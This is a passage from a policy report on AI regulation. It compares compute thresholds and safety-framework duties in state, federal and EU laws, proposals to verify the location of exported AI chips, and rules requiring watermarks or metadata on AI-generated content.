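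The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover a company's internal use of the model as well as public access. The first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The fine would be up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that defied an order for 30 days could owe $300 million.

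The government has already restricted a model without such a law. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that officials were caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers Congress had designed for other purposes, without giving the company due process.

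Congress had not acted on the larger proposals by mid-September. In June, a House committee approved a separate bill to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of September 17, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved that summer had reached the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

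### A number that stands in for capability

All of these laws and bills use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. Legislators want to cover dangerous models but can't list ones that don't exist yet. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and developers and regulators don't yet agree on which tests are reliable.

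Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which weakens fixed computation thresholds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, at that rate it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A model with that ability would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. To keep covering the same ability, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by 36 every two years.

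The American threshold already misses some leading models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws do not count these as frontier models, however capable they are, so the duties to publish risk summaries and report incidents do not apply to them. Anthropic can still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, and it is free to apply its framework to all of its models. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high, so regulators may struggle to check from outside which models a law covers.

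A company can also stay below a threshold on purpose, as railroads did when they limited trains to 79 miles an hour. A slower train is at least safer in a crash, but a more efficiently trained model may be just as dangerous as a larger one.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself. If California had divided its threshold by 36, the law would cover many more models, some of them well behind the leaders. Whether the law should cover them depends on its purpose. A law meant to address a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering its threshold as efficiency improves, while one meant to cover the leading developers has to adjust its threshold to what those developers are doing. SB 53 is aimed at the leading developers, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous and may need another law.

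Revenue tests keep the heavier duties off small companies, but they also exempt well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. Such a laboratory could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a framework in California, New York or Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by counting spending on AI development as well as revenue.

The laws differ in how easily officials can update the threshold:

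- The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.
- California's Department of Technology must recommend new definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.
- New York's regulator can add reporting requirements itself, but is expected to recommend changes to the law in its annual report.
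- Illinois's emergency management agency must include any recommended changes in its annual report from 2029.

In 1903, Congress gave the ICC a power like the Commission's by letting the agency raise the minimum share of cars with power brakes. If the states' threshold stays at 10²⁶ while efficiency improves, it will be a clear case of ossification. Only the statutes would keep it there, because no network of connected equipment depends on the number.

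### Principles first and rules later

Besides setting a threshold for which developers a law covers, legislators have to decide how precisely to tell those developers what to do. Schuett and colleagues argue that this choice depends on how much regulators know. A detailed rule gives a company certainty, but it can lead staff to tick boxes instead of thinking about the danger. A broad principle takes more work to enforce because somebody has to judge each case, but it still applies when circumstances change. It therefore suits a regulator who knows what result to seek but not which behavior will produce it.

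They propose choosing between rules and principles separately for each safety practice, and work through nine practices, including model evaluations, security for weights and monitoring for misuse. Some requirements could be detailed rules from the start. The rest would remain principles under close supervision while regulators quickly built the expertise to turn more of them into rules. The argument depends on seven assumptions, and events since 2024 support some more than others.

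| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Strong support. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of flaws in major operating systems, and federal officials began to reconsider their opposition to safety rules. |
| Many safety practices are still at an early stage | Strong support. Legislators added third-party evaluation to the California and New York bills and then removed it. |
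| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Some support. Leading companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Some support. California's legislature found that not all developers reported enough, although others published a good deal voluntarily. |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Strong support, especially from the improvised export controls of June 2026. |
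| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested. |
| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | Probably true of companies with over $500 million in revenue, but less clear for smaller ones. |

The sixth assumption matters most, because the proposal depends on regulators who can recognize a poor safety practice even if they could not have specified a good one. No state regulator has had a chance to show that it can do this. California's law gives officials no power to reject a framework as inadequate. European officials have that power, but they have been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

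Regulators may also be gaining expertise faster than the authors expected. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Officials could start writing more detailed rules sooner if this testing helps them understand the models well.

### When companies write their own standard

Critics object that a company that writes its own framework also sets the standard it has to meet. Penalties for breaking these commitments can make this worse by encouraging vagueness, since a promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test before every release. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He writes that the law provides no realistic way to make the company match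 its competitors.

Audits may not correct this if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He considers the clause well designed but doubts that the state has the capacity to run such a program. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have little experience applying such standards to frontier models.

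Published frameworks are still useful to outsiders. Bullock could compare xAI's framework with others because the law required the company to publish it. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. These duties give developers more reason to keep their commitments, though they don't require those commitments to be good.

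The railroads also wrote some of their own standards, including the height of drawbars. But their association had to choose a single height for every railroad, and the ICC would have chosen one if the association had not. Each AI developer writes its own framework, and no state official can replace a weak one.

The federal proposals would supply much of what is missing. Under the Great American AI Act, officials could set minimum standards for frameworks, and auditors would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. But Bullock notes that the draft does not clearly require a company to do anything when an auditor finds its precautions inadequate. He adds that the Secretary of Commerce, who would oversee the program, has been skeptical of concerns about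 AI safety.

The state laws therefore contain only half of what Schuett and colleagues recommend. They begin with broad duties but lack the close supervision that was supposed to make those duties effective. Illinois's audits are a step toward that supervision.

### Late standards and postponed dates

California's law took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while the coupler requirement took more than seven years. The short lead time was feasible because the law required little new work from the main developers, who had already published frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also write a framework without waiting for competitors or suppliers, whereas many railroads installing positive train control had to wait for both.

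New York's original law would have taken effect 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Amendments she sought delayed it by about nine months, to January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the delay gives developers more time to prepare.

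Europe's longest delays affect a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. Those rules depend on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The Commission refused at first, but proposed a postponement that November, citing the missing standards.

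The EU moved the main deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the Commission proposed more time instead.

The EU did not postpone its deadlines for developers of general-purpose models, although the code of practice was late too. It was due in May 2025 and appeared on July 10, about three weeks before the developers' duties took effect. The Commission could not fine companies for another year after that, and they have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

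In the United States, the bigger uncertainty is whether the state laws will survive. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and both federal proposals of 2026 would override at least part of them. A developer facing its first Illinois audit in 2028 therefore has some reason to delay preparing for it. The states have reduced the risk of wasted effort by letting companies meet their incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal system, if Congress creates one.

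## Proposals to require location checks and other controls in AI chips

State and European laws on frontier AI mostly do not require particular equipment. The closest thing to a hardware mandate in AI policy concerns the chips that developers use to train and run their models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, but smugglers have sold them there anyway. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the restrictions. Many members of Congress therefore want exporters to be able to show where their chips are.

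### Timing a chip's reply

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity, a process called attestation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how attestation can also show roughly where the chip is. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a short message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

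Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers 1,200 kilometers in that time, and the signal has to go out and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometers, because signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

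A slow reply gives less information. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, an area that includes both Singapore and part of southern China. The chip might be close to the server but on a congested network. Narrowing the area would require another try by the server or measurements from other landmarks, since the chip must lie within the limit that each landmark sets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using records of past delays to calculate the most likely location. This estimate is more precise than the physical limit but less certain.

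Researchers at Georgetown University say this method is accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't track a chip through shipping and storage. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters because customers can rent computing power from another country.

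Avellar and Grunewald recommend timing chips' replies for routine location checks, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also suggest that officials pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner could meet that deadline only if the chip was already in or near the right country.

### Other proposed controls

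Some researchers want chips or servers to do more than reveal their location, mostly to help governments verify future international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses licensing, which would disable chips in undeclared data centers. It also describes a form of usage reporting in which devices would record a random sample of the data passing between servers, to help a regulator check what a large group of chips was doing. Finally, it discusses tamper-proof servers that would run only work that complied with the rules.

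These functions differ in how much new equipment they need.

| Function | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Audits and inventories | No change to the chip |
| Location from timed replies | New firmware and software on suitable chips, and a network of landmark servers |
| Sampling of data between servers | Separate devices attached to the network |
| Licensing | Secure firmware, and possibly new chips |
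| Tamper-proof servers | New server hardware |

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip, and the chip's maker can update it after sale. The security that protects the firmware may be harder to change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the firmware protection on Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, is probably not secure enough for some controls, so those controls could require new chips.

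### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. Supporters have since softened it. A July redraft, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and extended the 180-day deadline to one year. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a longer revision, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

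| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Requirement for exported chips | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | A mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible way to verify location | Audits, statements by trusted companies, timed replies, or other methods that give "significant confidence" |
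| Products covered | Advanced chips, and computers containing them, in listed export-control classes | Similar classes, but only products designed or marketed for data centers |
| Additional controls | Commerce must study them within a year and require any it finds appropriate within two more | Commerce must study them within two years and may require them within two more |
| Waiver | None | Available to protect American competitiveness, under strict conditions |

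Both versions apply only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, and neither requires timed replies. The original requires every exported chip to have some form of location verification, whereas the revision requires only a reliable way to detect diversion. Under the revision, a company might comply by having an auditor periodically count the chips in a foreign data center, without any change to the chips.

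The revised wording comes close to a performance requirement, but it doesn't specify how reliable the check must be. Unlike the coupler rule of 1893, it has no obvious test, so the Commerce Department would have to devise one. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the available methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them.

The original bill required officials to study ways to modify the functions of smuggled chips, but the revision drops that requirement. Under the revision, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which could shut a chip down remotely; geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area; or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This limits what Congress is ordering, but it does not expressly prohibit Commerce from choosing one of these methods under another power.

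### The debate in Congress and abroad

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

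On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of December 4. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. As Faisal describes them, neither of these two would require a safeguard on the chip itself.

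The chip industry seems to have said different things in public and in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who once designed chips, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions.

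On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location, but it gave no starting date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a sales executive at an American server company who worries that new compliance rules will slow business with honest customers in Malaysia, but who would still adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval. American exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion, so customers there have a commercial reason to accept monitoring.

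Nvidia still rejects remote shutdown. It said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). China's cyber regulator had recently questioned the company about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). An American law requiring location checks would make such suspicions harder to dispel, even if it did not require a kill switch.

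The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill's location checks could compromise the systems that rely on the chips, including those of American allies. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, answers that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. This is a fair reply to the claim that the work is too difficult, but a weaker one to the security objection, because even a small addition can contain a serious flaw.

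Three companies that develop location technology also support the bill and have acknowledged that they would profit from it, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, which cites NBC. The companies argue that trustworthy checks would speed up export approvals and lead to larger orders.

### How ready the technology is

Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version of the timing method on H100 chips. In December 2025 The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* quotes the company describing a program that customers install themselves. The software, Fleet Intelligence, now monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips,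 so Nvidia can run it on a large scale, but that figure doesn't measure how many diverted chips it would catch.

Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation that Nvidia supports only on its newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. The H100 demonstration suggests that software could extend some form of checking to earlier chips, though perhaps with weaker security.

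Estimates of how long the work would take have shortened. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated timed replies as highly feasible but estimated that they would take two to four years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald included them among methods that governments and companies could introduce in about one year. Progress at Nvidia may partly explain the difference, but the two works may also differ in what they count as a finished system.

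Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to requiring location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The highest annual estimate is about half a percent of the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned in one quarter of 2026 from sales of less advanced chips to China. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's spending at about $12 million through 2031. These figures exclude what customers would spend on audits and on investigating alarms.

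False alarms could be a larger burden. If a system checked 100,000 chips daily and 0.1 percent failed because of network faults or repairs, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. The June amendment accounts for this by directing Commerce to give companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure.

### How long it would take to cover most chips

A feature that must be built into new chips can spread only as fast as owners buy them. Breakdowns lead to very few replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware failures. At that rate, replacing half the chips would take about 150 years.

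Chip retirement and sales growth matter much more. If owners retire every chip after five years, and every new chip has the feature from the day the requirement takes effect, the share of chips with the feature depends on how fast sales grow.

| Yearly growth in sales | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 38% | 64% | 81% |
| 100% | 52% | 77% | 90% |

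Under these assumptions, most chips would have the feature after one to three years. If chips lasted eight years and sales did not grow, reaching that point would take a little over four years. The share of computing power with the feature would rise faster than the share of chips, because newer chips are more powerful.

The Chip Security Act would allow a year for writing the rules, and most chips in the affected markets could have a basic check two to four years after enactment. Software updates could shorten this if customers also installed them on chips they already owned, but the June amendment covers only chips that are exported or transferred. An additional control that needed new hardware could take longer. Commerce would have up to two years to complete its first study and two more to impose a requirement, so most chips might not have the control until five to seven years after enactment.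 Chips already smuggled into China would remain outside the system.

### Keeping later designs open

Because chips are replaced slowly, both supporters and opponents of a mandate have an argument. If Congress required a control built into the silicon and it had a security flaw, the maker might be unable to repair it, and the last flawed chips could stay in use for five years. But if Congress waited, every chip sold before the next design would lack the control for just as long. The CAIS Action Fund says that trade associations want proof at a "global deployment scale" before any mandate, which it calls a catch-22 because the technology can't reach that scale unless companies deploy it first. Fleet Intelligence makes this less of an obstacle, since Nvidia can gather such evidence from its own customers before the government requires anything.

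Firmware and software avoid much of this difficulty because the maker can correct them after sale. A possible compromise is to put a general-purpose secure processor beside the AI chip and implement the specific check in software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could add location checks to such a system in less than a year. The same processor could later support licensing or other controls. That is its technical advantage, but it also gives Nvidia and foreign customers a reason to distrust it.

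Foster's plans carry a greater risk of lock-in. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes his proposal to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced chips. A fault in a licensing system could shut down a lawful data center, while a fault in a location check produces a false alarm. Congress would therefore need better evidence that the mechanism worked before requiring it. The railroads made a similar argument about train control in 1922.

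The June 2026 wording on location checks leaves more room for new designs than the original, because a company can use any method that reliably detects diversion. But both versions require techniques that are feasible and appropriate "on such date of enactment". This phrase prevents Commerce from requiring techniques that do not exist yet. Read literally, it also ties the basic requirement to methods available on the day the president signs the bill. The scheduled reviews could add better methods, but the last is due five years after enactment. Congress could avoid the problem by referring to techniques feasible at the time of export.

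Commerce could then define "reliable" in numbers, such as how soon an exporter must notice a missing chip and how many false alarms are acceptable, and approve any method that met those limits. If timed replies became common, it could add a narrow interface standard for the messages between chips and landmark servers, so that any maker's chips could work with any approved server. If Commerce instead named Fleet Intelligence as the accepted method, rival chipmakers could not use their own tools until the rule changed.

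## Requirements to mark content made by AI

The EU, California and China now require developers to mark AI-generated content. These rules come closer to interface standards than most other AI laws do, because marking depends on other companies. People often come across AI-generated pictures on sites the developer doesn't run, and the mark is useless there unless the site's software can read it. A chipmaker, by contrast, can check where its own chips are without help from competitors.

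### How marking works

The simplest method is to label the file in its metadata, the information stored with a picture or recording, such as its date. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), designed a signed version. The AI system records which tool made the file and when, calculates a short code from the contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Software that opens the file recalculates the code and checks the signature. If someone has changed the file without recording the edit, the codes no longer match.

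The signature makes the note hard to forge but not hard to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without the note. Social media platforms also often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator can add one by making tiny changes to the pixels, or by building a pattern into the random noise it starts from. A sound generator can add one by making changes too slight to hear. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but only a detector built for its pattern can find it, and some companies keep their detectors private.

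A developer can also keep a record of its system's output instead of marking the content. It can log the output itself or store a fingerprint, a compact description that changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Nobody can remove this record by altering the file, but the database keeps growing, and logging what people generate raises privacy problems.

### Detecting a watermark in text

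A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and usually several choices would fit. A secret rule can use the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a favored half and an unfavored half, with a different division after each word. When several choices would fit, the model picks favored words more often. Readers don't notice, but software that has the rule can count the favored words.

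A person who has never seen the rule will use favored words about half the time, so 200 words of their writing will contain about 100 of them, usually between 86 and 114. If the watermark raises the share to 70 percent, the detector will find about 140. In the table, "half rewritten" means that the watermark still affects word choice in only half of the positions.

| Passage | Expected by chance | Found | How often chance alone would give as many |
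|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, unedited | 10 | 14 | 1 time in 17 |
| 200 words, unedited | 100 | 140 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 200 words, half rewritten | 100 | 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 800 words, half rewritten | 400 | 480 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

Length therefore matters as much as editing. A university that flagged every 200-word answer with at least 120 favored words would wrongly accuse about 28 of every 10,000 students who wrote their own answers. At 800 words, with the same share of favored words, the evidence is as strong as it was for the unedited short passage.

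Experiments agree fairly well with this arithmetic. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who had designed a watermark of this kind, asked people to paraphrase marked text thoroughly. Their detector then needed about 800 words or word pieces on average to find the mark with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The method works less well on text that allows little choice of words, such as a list of dates or a line of code.

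### What the laws require

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026; rewritten September 30, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, sound and video | Images, sound and video | Text, images, sound and video files |
| Rule for the hidden mark | Names results | Lists the information to include | Lists the information and its place in the metadata |
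| Duties for platforms to read marks | None in the marking article | From January 1, 2027 | Since September 1, 2025 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The article requires these results without prescribing a technique, and it doesn't specify how much editing a mark must survive to count as robust. A separate clause requires those who use such systems to disclose deepfakes. The maximum fine for violating these rules is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

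The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 to give existing systems four extra months to comply. That period ended on December 2, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published on June 10, 2026, is more specific about technique. Companies that sign it promise to mark most images, recordings, videos and formatted documents with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model handles). Logging or fingerprinting is optional and does not suffice by itself.

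A company can depart from these design requirements and use another technique, even a single one, if it proves to regulators that the result is at least as good. The code lists changes that marks should withstand, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, but it sets no passing score. Until recognized benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks by its own methods, subject to review by regulators.

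California's first version, from 2024, combined both approaches. It required a hidden mark to carry the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. The mark also had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as was technically feasible, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies:

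- From January 2027, large platforms must detect marks that follow widely adopted specifications, show users what the marks contain, and not knowingly strip them.
- From the same date, sites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly offer one that leaves its output unmarked.
- From January 2028, new cameras and phones must mark genuine recordings by default, where this is technically feasible.

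The penalty is $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a single duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million.

The first duties had been in force for 59 days when California enacted SB 1000, which rewrote the law. The rewrite took effect at once and removed the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the bill, quotes the sponsor as saying that the old law no longer described the leading technologies accurately. The June version required marks to comply or work with widely adopted specifications, and no longer required providers to offer users a visible label. California's legislature has changed this technical rule twice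 in two years, so it is at least capable of keeping such rules from ossifying.

China's rules are the most detailed. They require visible labels on content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels in the metadata of files. A mandatory national standard specifies the metadata field and its contents, including codes for the company that made the file and the platform that spread it. It also specifies how the visible label must look. On an image, for example, the height of the letters must be at least 5 percent of the length of the shortest side. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

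Chinese platforms must check for the hidden label and add a visible notice. If the label is missing but the user says AI made the content, the notice says that AI may have made it. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, the notice says that AI is suspected. These grades reflect the evidence better than a simple yes or no, because a missing label is only weak evidence that a person made the content.

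### How many systems and platforms comply

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied. They made at least two images with each and looked for marks in the files, the documentation and any available code. Nineteen systems, or 38 percent, used machine-readable marks, although five marked only some images.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a mark |
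|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| Product that discloses its use of another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on the sharing site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Product that uses a model under its own brand without crediting the developer | 15 | 3 |

Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used watermarks, including one that also used metadata. Six of the eight watermarks came from a free software library that the model developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in their popular models. Many other products built on the same models had no detectable watermark, so a watermark added by the model developer often doesn't reach the user.

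Nine systems put a visible label on their pictures, but five of them let users remove it, in some cases for a fee. The other four are the 8 percent that Rijsbosch and colleagues count as labeling deepfakes adequately.

Platforms did little better in 2025. That October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA metadata to eight large social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, in the video's description. One video is a very small sample, but the publication Indicator found something similar when it tested 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos, of which the platforms labeled about 30 percent. Both tests came before California's duty for platforms, which starts next month.

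Image watermarks appear to last less well when someone is trying to remove them. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested UnMarker, an attack that needs no access to the detector, on several types of watermark. Afterward, even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43 percent of images. Ordinary cropping or compression is much milder, so this figure measures only how well watermarks withstand deliberate removal.

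### The case for a deadline

Developers and platforms have reason to wait for one another, because each gains little unless developers mark most pictures and platforms read the marks. California addresses this by starting its platform duty five months after the first duties for developers.

But a common date would not be enough by itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many providers want to sell content that shows no sign of being AI-generated. These providers would lose customers by adding marks even if all their competitors did the same, so only a credible penalty would persuade them. Large developers have their own reason to mark content, because training new models on AI-generated material can make those models worse, and marks help to filter it out. This may partly explain why eight of the ten companies using their own models already marked their content.

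The European deadline has changed some companies' behavior. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the code and began watermarking its Claude model's output worldwide as the rules took effect. The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organizations had signed the code's section for providers by November 18, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, but a company can comply with Article 50 without signing, and all three had products with some kind of mark when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them.

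Industry opposition in California also faded. TechNet, a trade association, was among the opponents of the original bill in 2024, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In June 2026 it offered to support SB 1000 if it was amended, and nobody formally opposed the bill. This may be due as much to the softer text as to any new enthusiasm for marking.

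### Immature methods, open models and false assurance

The code itself supports much of the critics' technical argument. It says that no single technique now meets all four of Article 50's requirements in most cases, and it lets companies restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts because the results may mislead. SB 1000's sponsor similarly acknowledged that file compression or added noise could defeat some methods. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject another of the critics' claims, that watermarks spoil AI writing.

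Marking requirements are harder to apply to open models. Article 50 covers finished systems released under open-source licenses but not the models inside them, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights has no duty to mark anything. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the watermarking software, and the code of practice only asks signatories with open licenses to warn users against tampering with metadata. California's rule for download sites will apply to some of these systems, but not to the copies people already have.

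The people most eager to deceive will therefore find it easiest to avoid the mark. A mandate can still help with the much larger amount of content made by people who use popular products and never think about marks, as long as viewers don't assume that unmarked pictures are genuine.

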